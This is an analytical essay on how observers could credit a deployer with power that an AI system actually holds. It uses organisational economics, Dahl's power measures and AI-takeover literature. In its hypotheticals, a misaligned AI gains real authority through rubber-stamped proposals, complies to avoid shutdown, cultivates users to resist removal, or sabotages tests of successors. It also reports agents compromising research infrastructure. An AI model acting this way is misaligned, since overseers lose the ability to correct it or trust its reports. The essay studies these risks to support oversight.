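# Mistaking an AI system's power for that of the company or government deploying it

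## What it means for an AI, and not its deployer, to hold power

AI systems act in somebody's name. A bank's trading system trades with the bank's money, and a defence ministry's targeting software works with the ministry's weapons. If such a system gained influence of its own, outsiders would probably first notice a change in the bank or the ministry, and they might respond to the organisation without asking about the system. Research on AI risk covers both AI systems that might seize power and people who might use AI to seize power. Mistaking an AI's power for that of the organisation running it means misjudging which of these is happening.

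Suppose a company uses an AI system to trade its capital, plan its lobbying and direct its research, including the research that produces the system's successor. Human managers sign off on the results. Over two years the company's profits multiply, several legislatures adopt rules that suit it, and its products pull ahead of every competitor's. The company's accounts and filings could look the same whether the managers still steer the system or lost the ability to do so a year ago and now sign whatever it produces. A foreign government's analysts, working from the accounts, filings and products, would naturally conclude, perhaps rightly, that an ambitious firm, perhaps backed by its own government, is becoming dangerously strong. They would then recommend measures against the firm, such as export controls or a subsidised competitor at home.

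The claim that the analysts could be making a mistake has four steps:

1. An AI system gains influence of its own.
2. The gain shows up as the deployer's, in its profits, contracts or victories.
3. Observers respond to the deployer. Rivals try to check it, and its home government may protect it.
4. Nobody checks the AI's share of the power.

Any of these steps can fail. The AI may have no influence of its own, in which case the foreign government has understood the situation correctly. Measures against the company may also restrain the AI, since a company that cannot buy chips will struggle to run more copies of its system. Showing that an AI could gain influence therefore does not show that the influence would go unchecked.

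### The parties and the outcomes

A deployer is the company or government that runs an AI system and in whose name the system acts. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act similarly defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", and a provider as one that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The trading company is both. A ministry that runs a purchased model is only a deployer, so observers can credit what the AI does to either the ministry or the provider. Applying the legal definition also means assuming that the deployer has authority over the system, which is in doubt here.

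An AI's own influence is its ability to bring about outcomes that its deployer did not choose and could not readily reverse. For example, a trading system that makes a purchase nobody ordered has little influence of its own if a manager can sell the position the next morning.

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more broadly, to include behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of particular communities or of society as a whole. By that definition, a system that faithfully helps its owner cheat everyone else could count as misaligned. The conflict that matters for deciding who holds the power is the one between the AI and its deployer.

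In international relations, a state "balances" when it arms, finds allies or otherwise acts to check a party whose power it sees as a threat. It can only balance against the power it perceives, so if it misjudges who holds the power, it may balance against the wrong party.

Observers might confuse an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than any group of humans hold decisive power, with a human power grab, in which a few people use obedient AI systems to seize it. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how small groups could do this and includes the example of a chief executive who uses AI to plant secret loyalties in other systems.

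### What an AI needs in order to have power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales defines power as roughly whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives", a definition he takes from earlier writing on takeover. Money counts, as does control of computing or energy technology. The definition does not depend on legal ownership, so the trading company's capital adds to the AI's power to the extent that the AI alone decides where the money goes, even though the company owns it.

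Bales sets out a two-part argument for why AI systems might acquire money and technology. First, some systems will be goal-driven, meaning that they select actions because those actions promote some goal. Designers may build them that way, or the structure may emerge in training. Second, money and technology help with almost any goal, so many goal-driven systems will tend to acquire them. Bales mostly assumes this argument in order to ask what would follow from it. His own guess is that AI will not seek power insatiably.

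None of this requires consciousness. A chess program selects moves because they lead towards a win, and we can predict that it will take an undefended queen without knowing whether it feels anything. Bales credits a referee with the objection that a system must "give a damn", in the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase, to be goal-driven, and that only an embodied creature in a social world can do that. Bales thinks this should shift our views somewhat. But he replies that engineers might one day build systems that do give a damn, and that a less demanding kind of goal-directedness may be enough to raise the worry anyway.

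*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) reaches a similar view from law and public policy. It classes certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, and calls this a "functional, not ontological, claim". It argues that AI systems can count as actors without having human qualities, just as states and enterprises do. The paper seems right that an actor need not be conscious, but it is less convincing about power, because its examples include systems that screen job applicants and decide on loans. Those decisions have large effects, but an employer or a bank delegated them to the system and could often take them back.

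Bales also distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, which Bales calls domination, the other party loses by definition. But one party can gain power-to without others losing. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may grow rich while the patients grow healthier. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to, so it doesn't by itself show that humans would lose.

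This helps explain why the foreign government's error would be easy to make. The AI's power-to and the company's can grow together for years, as the company gets richer and its managers become able to do more. An analyst looking for signs that the company was getting weaker relative to its own AI would find none. But power-over is an ability that a party can have without using. An AI might be able to get its way against the company's managers even if its goals have never yet differed from theirs.

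The extreme outcomes that Bales considers include incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build decent lives, and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Both become plausible mainly if AI systems have goals of vast scope, and Bales finds the existing arguments for that speculative. Misattribution, which means crediting one party with power or acts that belong to another, requires much weaker assumptions. One AI in one organisation, steering outcomes that its deployer cannot undo, would be enough. The system would not have to use force. Bales points out that force invites retaliation, possibly with the help of other AI systems, and that an AI might do better by growing wealthy, trading with people and employing them. From outside, this would look much like ordinary business success.

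Other writers do not count AI systems among the holders of power. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist, and treat AI as something that enables an actor to acquire power. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) likewise concentrates on the power that people have over one another. Both works reflect a choice of subject more than an argument that AI systems cannot hold power, and Stead and Hobbs's definition could apply to an AI system without any change to its wording.

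*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that people in organisations persistently open up a gap between formal authority (the recognised right to decide) and real authority (effective control over the decision), and that an AI agent has no similar tendency. This may well be true of software that answers one query at a time and has no goal beyond it. It is doubtful for a goal-driven system of the kind Bales describes, because effective control over decisions is useful for almost any goal.

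### Four cases

Rose Hadshar's *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* sorts the possibilities into a two-by-two grid. One axis is whether humans or AI systems end up with concentrated power, and the other is whether the concentration came from power-seeking or was emergent. Hadshar later explained the second axis as the difference between some actor trying to concentrate power and the system as a whole producing that result without anyone planning it. This distinction is separate from speed, since a cabal of politicians could follow a ten-year plan for dictatorship, while unplanned competition could disempower most people within months.

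The trading company could sit in several places on this grid, depending on its leader and its AI.

| Case | Place on Hadshar's grid | Who holds the power | Is it a mistake to credit the deployer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI, ambitious leader | Human, power-seeking | The leader | No |
| Disloyal AI, unaware leader | AI, power-seeking | The AI | Yes |
| Disloyal AI, ambitious leader | Power-seeking, between human and AI | Both, in shares that may change | Partly |
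| Neither disloyal AI nor ambitious leader | Emergent, on either side | Possibly nobody in particular | Depends on what the deployer can still reverse |

If the AI is obedient and the leader controlling it is ambitious, a foreign government is right to worry about the humans. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenarios, considers it all too plausible that the head of an AI company could use such an AI to become an effective dictator. Even then, it may be too broad to call the company the threat, because its board and staff could know as little about the plan as outsiders do. Blaming the whole company would misidentify which humans hold the power, but the AI would still have none of its own.

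Misattribution is clearest when an AI is disloyal and the leader deploying it doesn't know. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how this might happen at a company that hands its AI research over to AI agents. If those agents were misaligned, they could sabotage the tests of the next system. The developer would not know that the new system was misaligned and would put it to work on the research too. Each successor would be more capable than the last. This "misalignment cycle" is a threat scenario, although the paper points to misaligned agents that have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. A chief executive in this position could sincerely assure a foreign government that the company was in charge.

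A deployer's ambition and its AI's disloyalty can also go together. Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that someone who attempts a coup with AI would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the coup and cannot easily use people to watch over it, since most people would oppose the plot. Finnveden also asks how to classify a coup after which the AIs are almost certain to end up in control, but keep a human leader in place for now because it is convenient for international politics. The leader believes the coup succeeded, and a government that balanced against this leader would be responding to a real threat but overlooking the larger one from the AIs.

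It is harder to say who holds power when no one has planned to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken the means by which people influence the economy, culture and the state, such as voting and consumer choice. The trading company might keep its AI in charge only because any firm that went back to human traders would go under. Its managers would then have less power than outsiders suppose, but it would be just as wrong to assume that the AI had a plan.

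Hadshar warns against drawing strict lines between the grid's categories, since most real scenarios would mix them, and does not treat the grid as the best way to think about AI risk. One reason is that a takeover by misaligned AI might leave power spread among many actors, none of them human. This matters for balancing because foreign governments would then see several moderately successful companies, none of which looked strong enough to warrant resistance.

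### Cause, control and responsibility

Suppose the trading system buys up most of the supply of a metal that the foreign country's arms industry needs, and the price triples. "Who did this?" could mean who caused the purchase, who controls the capacity to do it again, or who should answer for it. The AI selected the trades, so it is at least a large part of the cause. The company will probably have to answer for them, because it owns the money and holds the trading licence. Both could be true whether or not the managers could stop the next purchase.

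People separate cause from blame when researchers ask about each. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants a story in which a user tells an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the AI does so. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI at 62 as a cause but only 47 for blame, and the user at 82 as a cause and 87 for blame. They also rated how far each party could have foreseen the harm and how likely the harm would have been without that party. None of these ratings covers who controls whether the harm happens again, which is the most important of the three questions for a foreign government.

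To assign responsibility for an AI agent's act, investigators must find the person who sent the agent before they can ask whether that person was at fault. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of liability for AI agents, imagines a network intrusion in which the logs show an agent identifying itself as a version of Anthropic's Claude. The wrongdoer might be a single user, so it would be naive to conclude that Anthropic ordered the break-in. Even if investigators find the person who should perhaps answer for the intrusion, that person may have no means of preventing another.

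*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable test for control: a party is in control if it can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, and reliably achieve them. Control is always relative to a particular party and a particular level. The company's board might set and meet a profit target every year, and so be in control at that level, but have no say over which markets the system enters or which governments it antagonises. The paper also argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone can be enough. If the foreign government learned that the managers could not stop the metal purchases, it would still have to find out whether the AI could direct the purchases towards a goal, or whether nobody could.

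## How an AI's influence can build up under its deployer's name

The trading company's managers might take their AI system's advice, let it settle some matters alone, trust it with money, have it build the software the company runs on, and come to depend on it. The system could gain power in these ways even though the managers would probably never decide to hand it over. Human subordinates have gained power over their employers in much the same ways. Outsiders would attribute any influence the system gained to the company.

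### Advice that leaders adopt

Suppose the system recommends which markets to enter and the managers make the decision. Outsiders would see meeting minutes, a signature and perhaps a statement of the company's reasons, which the system may have drafted. Who was in control depends largely on how much the managers knew about the options, which outsiders could not see.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled this problem for human organisations in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). A principal, such as a chief executive, hires an agent, such as a division manager, to look into several possible projects. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some are so bad that neither would choose one at random. Both then investigate. The principal has probability E of learning what every project would yield, and the agent has probability e. More effort raises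 these probabilities, but both dislike effort.

The principal has formal authority, so a principal who knows the options picks the best one. If neither the principal nor the agent knows them, nothing happens. If only the agent knows them, the agent proposes the one it prefers, and the principal approves it because it is likely to be better than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in these cases the agent has real authority.

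The cost of rubber-stamping depends on how well the two parties' preferences match. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the agent's favourite project is also the principal's. If the principal's favourite yields a profit of B and the agent's yields nothing when the two differ, the principal can expect, before the cost of investigating:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

The first part is the profit from decisions the principal makes with knowledge. The second part is the profit from approving the agent's proposals.

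In the trading company, the managers are the principal and the AI is the agent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the managers face 1,000 decisions in a year, with E = 0.1, e = 0.95 and α = 0.9.

| What happens | Number of decisions |
|---|---|
| The managers know the options themselves and choose | 100 |
| Only the AI knows the options, and its proposal is also the managers' best option | about 769 |
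| Only the AI knows the options, and its proposal is not what informed managers would have picked | about 86 |
| Neither knows the options, and the company does nothing | 45 |

The managers approve 855 proposals that they can't judge independently, about 90% of the decisions the company acts on. The company's records would list all 955 decisions as its own. They would show few signs of disagreement, since the managers would overrule the AI only about ten times, all among the 100 decisions they understand for themselves.

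This doesn't mean the managers are careless. They would earn 100B in the year if they ignored the AI and investigated no more than before, but they earn about 869B by approving its proposals. An outsider would see profits grow almost ninefold under the same managers and might well conclude that the managers had become formidable.

The managers also have less reason to check as the AI improves. Learning about a decision for themselves is worth (1 − αe)B to them, because it helps only when the AI would not have led them to the best option anyway. With α at 0.9, that value is 0.55B if the AI understands half of the decisions, but only 0.145B if it understands 95% of them. Managers who weigh the effort of checking against its value would check less, and E would fall.

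Aghion and Tirole also show how a subordinate can gain real authority while the boss keeps every formal right. A boss with many subordinates has less time to learn about each one's work. Urgency also limits how much the boss can learn, because a long investigation uses up the time in which the project would be profitable. A subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's does better by withholding information that would make the boss's investigation easier. A manager supervising a dozen fast AI agents would face the first two problems even if the agents were perfectly loyal.

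### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, the principal can reverse any decision for free. If the managers could also cancel the 86 unsuitable deals for free as soon as they noticed them, the AI would have real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense but little influence of its own. In an extension of the model that is closer to this problem, the agent can start projects without approval and stopping them is expensive, so the principal only steps in when a project would lose more than it costs to stop. An AI could therefore gain influence just because its past decisions were expensive to undo.

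The model also assumes that the agent's favourite project never makes the principal worse off than doing nothing, which is why it makes sense for the principal to approve proposals without checking them. But a misaligned AI might favour something that would ruin the company. Managers who took this possibility seriously might refuse to approve anything they had not checked, and then the AI would lose most of its real authority.

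But they would have to know about the danger. The model assumes that the principal knows α, though a company cannot easily measure how often its AI's aims match its own. An AI with hidden aims might also propose only suitable options for years so that it would be trusted on one decision that mattered to it. The basic model does not account for this strategy because it covers only a single round of decisions.

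Finally, in the model, an agent who knows the options is never wrong about them. A real AI system makes mistakes, so some of the company's 86 unsuitable deals could be ordinary errors. Errors can do a lot of damage without giving the AI any ability to steer events.

### Decisions, money and contracts

The company might stop requiring approval for some of the AI's decisions. Outsiders would see trades, prices and replies to customers, perhaps faster or in greater numbers than a human staff could manage, but all in the company's name.

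With the values above, letting the AI decide whenever it knew the options would make little difference. It would make 950 decisions instead of 855, and the managers would make the five that it could not. Of the 95 decisions that changed hands, only about ten would turn out differently. This assumes that both sides keep investigating as much as before, whereas Aghion and Tirole expect a principal who delegates to investigate less. Even so, requiring a human to approve every decision would do little to keep power with humans who know very little about what they are approving.

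An AI's decisions are harder to reverse when it directs the company's capital, because it can make commitments to others on the company's behalf. Suppose it signs a ten-year contract to buy a metal. A manager who objects in the second year would have to pay to end the contract, and the supplier may already have built a mine to fulfil it. To a foreign government, the contract would look like a company securing its supplies.

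In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala points out that developers might voluntarily free an AI, rather than try to confine it as in the usual story, and might even put it in control of a major corporation. The AI would then have the corporation's resources without having to steal them or hide from anyone.

Some legal scholars have asked whether such a company would need any humans at all. In the United States, a limited liability company (LLC) normally has members, who own it, and an operating agreement, which governs how it acts. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in 2014 and in later papers that a person could:

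1. set up an LLC as its only member,
2. adopt an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a piece of software decides, and
3. leave the LLC, so that it has no members.

If the LLC survived the third step, the software could in practice own property, make contracts and go to court through it. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, developed the argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). LoPucki thought that criminals would find such companies especially useful, and that governments competing for company registrations would be slow to ban them.

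The dispute is mostly about the third step. Some state laws dissolve an LLC after 90 days without a member. Bayern answers that the operating agreement can change this default rule, and that two LLCs might also own each other. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, deny that existing law lets software take over a company this way. LLC statutes presuppose that somebody owns the company, and a court could reasonably refuse to read them as creating a new kind of legal person by accident. No court seems to have settled the question.

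It may not matter much for misattribution who is right. A human owner who signs whatever the software decides would give the software most of the same abilities without any new legal arrangement, and outsiders would see an ordinary company with a human owner. They might not notice a company without members either, since some US states do not require an LLC to name its members in public filings. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues complain more broadly that private law lets firms deploy AI at scale without a clear account of who is responsible when the AI is in effect the decision-maker.

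### Code that only the AI understands

A company can become unable to manage without its AI even if it keeps the right to switch it off. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than nine-tenths of the company's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. From outside, Anthropic looks like a company that releases software quickly, and customers cannot tell whether any engineer could still explain how the software works.

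One example in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has the same structure as Aghion and Tirole's model. Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer had formal authority, but would have real authority only if they could tell a good fix from a bad one without relying on Claude's tests.

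That ability can fade if people stop using it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with faulty experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as AI agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. OpenAI presents this as removing a bottleneck, which it probably did, but people also learn how a system works by fixing it together. E could therefore fall because fewer people are able to investigate, and not only because the principal chooses to investigate less, as in the model.

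The same OpenAI report contains good evidence that a deployer can still stop systems its research depends on, even when this causes considerable disruption. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used to run training. It also paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, on its latest models for two weeks.

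Restricting one model, however, did little to reduce the total amount of work. In August, OpenAI limited its Astra model to more secure research environments. The following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models in the training OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but greater use by other models offset about 85% of the decline. A deployer may find it much easier to replace one AI with another than to replace AI with people. Being easy to replace would be a serious weakness for an AI trying to hold on to influence, and the deployer's dependence on AI in general would not help it unless the replacement shared its aims.

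### Staff and customers who rely on it

People who rely on an AI have a reason to resist its removal. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up, hypothetically, for three months of access to the most advanced agents. The median answer was 40% of the headcount. The respondents didn't have to act on their answers, so the real figure might be lower. The result still suggests that a manager who tried to withdraw the agents would meet opposition from colleagues.

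Customers can have the same effect. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. This could have happened without the model wanting to stay or doing anything to cause the protest. But a system that did want to stay would benefit from users like these and could try to cultivate them.

Outsiders would see high renewal rates, loyal users and employees who speak against new restrictions, all normal signs of a successful product. These would also make the AI's decisions harder to reverse, because a company that is afraid to withdraw a system has to accept more of what the system does.

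### How control could shift without an escape

Writers on AI risk have described similar processes, usually without a formal model. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) considers several ways an AI might gain the power to act autonomously. It might escape, its owners might release it, or it might stay contained but gain effective control because the people meant to check its advice lack the time, knowledge or confidence to do so. As the AI establishes a good record, people follow its recommendations routinely and find them harder to challenge. Officials in the AI 2027 scenario come to depend on AI advice in much this way.

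Sotala adds a motive, avoiding blame, that Aghion and Tirole's model does not include. An official who turns out to be wrong can point to the AI's recommendation if they followed it, but has no excuse if they overrode it. In the model, managers who know the best option always choose it. If they also worry about blame, they may go along with the AI even on some of the 100 decisions they understand.

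Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes this process happening across society through many AI systems. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote the essay before AI agents did much work in companies. He offered it as a more realistic picture than the usual one of a sudden attack by a malicious AI. He first argues that machine learning makes us better at getting "what we can measure", which often differs from what we want. An AI might, for example, increase an investor's wealth on paper while the investor's control over resources shrinks. He then argues that training might produce systems that try to expand their own influence, since behaving well is a good way for such a system to be kept and given more to do. These systems could seem useful for years and then fail together during a crisis.

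In the first part of Christiano's account, the trading company's managers lose control while profits rise, but the AI has no plan to take control from them. In the second, the AI seeks influence without the managers knowing. The second part requires a much stronger assumption, that training produces influence-seeking systems and that tests fail to catch them.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, does not rely on that assumption. It starts by observing that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI systems supplied the labour and most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government could neglect its citizens, as some oil-funded governments do. The effects could also reinforce one another. Companies that gained wealth from AI could press for laws that favoured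 further automation, which would make them wealthier still.

The main objection is that somebody would still own the AI. Suppose that developers can prevent AI systems from lying egregiously, that the law does not let AI systems own property, and that there is no all-out war. Shareholders would then collect the profits from AI-run companies and could put the AI to other uses if they disliked the results. Voters and politicians could see that policies were making people miserable and change them. Under these conditions, it is hard to explain how all humans would lose power, and more likely that some would end up with far too much. If the conditions fail because AI systems do lie and tamper with the evidence, the problem is a more familiar kind of AI takeover.

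Defenders of the argument can reply that ownership already gives people less control than it seems to. Most shareholders have little idea what their companies are doing, and many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in theirs. An owner who notices a harmful practice may not be able to afford to stop it if competitors continue. An AI also might not need legal rights if a person were willing to lend it a name and a bank account.

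The reply is persuasive about knowledge but less so about power. Shareholders who know little about a company can still sell their shares or replace its board, and companies do mostly make money for their owners. The owners' power depends on whether they could still redirect the AI, which requires honest information about results and an alternative to turn to. As long as they have both, a foreign government that credits the company's power to its owners is roughly right. But competition could remove the alternative, and then the owners would have less power than the government thought.

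### How much companies delegate now

Some of the most detailed figures come from the research departments of AI companies, which probably delegate more to AI than most employers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, 2026, estimates that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over this period, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, in addition to having better agents.

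*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The agents therefore did best at a form of oversight, work that helps humans keep track of new AI systems.

Delegation is growing quickly. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth more than $600 a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. This fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, and more than two-thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Running time does not measure how much of the output was useful, but the figures suggest that each researcher has a lot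 of work to supervise.

People still appear to make the larger choices. OpenAI reported in September that humans set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to pause or deploy systems. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. But the division of labour may be changing. In interviews for the November report, staff said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from humans, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model.

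Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's. The estimate depends partly on ratings that Claude produced. Anthropic has been unusually open in publishing it, but outsiders who want to know how much a company has handed over to its AI may have to rely partly on the AI's own assessment.

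None of these figures is evidence that the systems have aims of their own. If α were 1 in the worked example, so that the AI's preferences always matched the managers', the 86 unsuitable decisions would disappear. The managers would still delegate just as much, because they would approve 855 of the AI's proposals without understanding the options.

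## Why results alone do not show who holds the power, and what would

If the trading company's managers approve almost everything their AI proposes, the managers and the AI will have nearly the same record of success. An outsider who sees the company repeatedly get its way cannot tell whether it is the managers or the AI who lead. Political scientists had the same problem in the 1950s, when they tried to measure how much power individual US senators had.

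### Dahl's senators

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all comply, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A police officer who sends the same drivers down a side street does have power over them. Dahl therefore measured power by how much A changes the probability that B does something. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance once his professor threatens to fail him if he doesn't, the professor's power over his holiday reading is 0.98.

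A senator can work for a bill, work against it or do nothing. Let p1 be the chance that the Senate passes a bill when the senator works for it, p2 the chance when he works against it, and p3 the chance when he does nothing. His power as a supporter is p1 − p3, and his power as an opponent is p3 − p2. When Dahl added the two together, p3 cancelled out:

M* = p1 − p2

A senator scores 1 if he always gets the result he works for, and 0 if the Senate is equally likely to pass a bill whichever side he takes.

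Dahl and two colleagues wanted to rank 34 senators who had served continuously from 1946 to 1954. Nobody had kept systematic records of what senators did before each vote, so the researchers treated a senator's vote as a sign of how he had worked beforehand. They compared the senators in pairs instead of using M*, but Dahl points out that M* would have the same weakness with the same data.

The ranking may give credit to senators who only followed. Dahl imagines one who takes no position in advance, guesses how the majority will vote and votes that way. If he always guessed correctly, he would get the highest rank, even though the Senate controlled his vote and he controlled nobody else's. Dahl calls such a senator a chameleon, and a chameleon who follows one particular leader a satellite. Nearly every seasoned observer considered Senator Walter George the most powerful man in the Senate,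 and Senator Clyde Hoey also ranked high on both foreign policy and taxes. If Hoey had always followed George, he would have ranked as high as George with no influence at all. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey did this, and the votes could not have provided any, because they would have looked the same either way.

Suppose that 100 proposals come before a company's board. The chief executive asks an AI about each one and always takes the side it recommends. The AI favours 60 proposals and opposes 40. The board adopts 57 of the 60 and 2 of the 40. The executive's p1 is 0.95 and p2 is 0.05, so M* is 0.90. The AI's M* is also 0.90. The executive could be the AI's satellite, but the AI could equally be the executive's satellite if it has learned to recommend whatever the executive already favours. An analyst working from the board's minutes would probably credit the executive without considering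 either possibility, since the minutes need not mention the AI.

Other measures of power don't solve the problem. William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) compared five formal definitions, including Dahl's, and found at least four distinct meanings among them. One of the five, by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, measures how often a voter could cast the vote that completes a majority. An AI without a vote would score zero, even if it had influenced many votes. The voters' scores also add up to one, so somebody always has power by this definition. Riker gives the example of three people who have equal influence over an outcome and none over one another. Each has a power of one third by Shapley and Shubik's definition and zero by Dahl's. Dahl's answer of zero may be the better one for a company whose managers and AI are both doing what competition forces them to do.

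Dahl's remedy for the satellite problem was to observe what people do before the vote. If Hoey waits to hear from George, researchers can count Hoey as having done nothing. Dahl also described an imaginary company, the XYZ Corporation, whose employees immediately comply with every new policy the president announces. An investigation then finds that the head of sales had proposed each policy to the president first. Dahl doubted that researchers could often collect observations like these. If they did not exist for the Senate, which does much of its work in public, he asked, "for what institutions are they likely to exist?"

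Even a full record of who spoke first could mislead. If the head of sales proposes only what the president is known to like, the president has power over the head of sales, even though the head of sales always speaks first. David Baldwin explains in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl changed his definition of power in 1976 to focus on whether A's preferences lead to the change in B's behaviour, which makes such anticipated reactions easier to account for. This matters for AI systems because developers often train them on human approval. A system that has learned what its managers approve of would still be following their preferences even when it spoke first.

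Voting records also leave out proposals that never came up. Baldwin recounts Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's 1962 criticism that studies of who wins decisions overlook people who can keep an issue off the agenda. Baldwin thinks Dahl's basic concept of power covers this, even if a count of successful proposals does not. An AI that picks which five of fifty investments to show its managers may have done most of the choosing before they have anything to disagree with.

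### How much a result should change an analyst's mind

We can put the same point in terms of probability, using invented figures. Suppose that 1,000 companies use AI as heavily as the trading company does, and that the AI steers in 50 of them, or 5%. Suppose also that 30% of the companies in each group triple their revenue in two years. Finally, suppose that leaders order a change of course and nothing changes in 40% of the companies where the AI steers. The same thing happens in 2% of the others, because software fails and people misread instructions.

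| What the analyst observes | Companies where the AI steers | Companies where the managers steer | Chance that the AI steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Revenue triples | 15 | 285 | 5% |
| An order to reverse course goes unheeded | 20 | 19 | about 51% |
| No order goes unheeded | 30 | 931 | about 3% |

The tripled revenue is equally likely in both groups, so the analyst's estimate of the probability that the AI is in control stays at 5%. The ignored order is 20 times more likely if the AI is in control, so it raises the odds from 1:19 to 20:19, or about 51%.

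Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, calls this property of evidence diagnosticity in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness it is, because many illnesses cause fever. Heuer recommends listing all the plausible explanations and asking how likely each piece of evidence would be under each one. Analysts who do this often find that most of the evidence for their favourite explanation also fits the others. Profits, contracts and market share are probably evidence of this kind. They show that something has made the company stronger, but not whether it was the managers or the AI.

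A probability of 51% is inconclusive. It may be enough to make a government prefer responses that work whoever is responsible, but it depends heavily on the starting probability. An analyst who started at 1% would reach only about 17%. A second ignored order would raise the first analyst's estimate from 51% to about 95% if the two incidents were independent, but one software fault could easily have caused both.

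An AI that avoided open disagreement would also produce few ignored orders. Defying a direct order draws attention and could get a system shut down, so a system with aims of its own would have a reason to comply. If such systems ignored orders in only 4% of their companies, the analyst would find two incidents among the 50 companies and 19 among the 950. An incident would raise the figure from 5% to only about 10%, and a clean record would leave it almost unchanged. The AI might lose very little by obeying. In the worked example of Aghion and Tirole's model, the managers overruled the AI about ten times in a year and approved 855 proposals they could not judge. An AI that gave way all ten times would still have got what it wanted on the 855.

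This creates a problem for investigators. Heuer distinguishes an unproven hypothesis, which has no evidence for it, from a disproved one, which has evidence against it. He argues that analysts should not dismiss deception just because they see no sign of it, since a well-executed deception would leave few signs that are easy to find. Dahl gives the opposite warning in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, published a year after the paper on senators. He complains that people can state the belief in hidden rulers in a form that is "virtually impossible to disprove", because whenever the visible leaders turn out not to be in charge, a believer can suppose that others stand behind them. Someone convinced that the AI is in charge could likewise take any defiance as proof and assume that any obedience is a trick.

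Both warnings seem right, and analysts can respect both by deciding beforehand which findings would lower their estimate that the AI steers the company. An analyst who would accept no evidence against that idea has stopped investigating it. If managers dropped a profitable policy against the AI's advice, carried out the change without its help and kept to it for a year, the estimate should fall a long way.

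### Why observers tend to credit the deployer

Observers bring a bias to the question of whether the managers or the AI hold power. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied how governments misread one another, proposed that they tend to see each other's behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Officials know about the bargaining and muddle inside their own government, but they mostly see the finished policy of a foreign one, and the simplest explanation for that policy is that somebody planned it.

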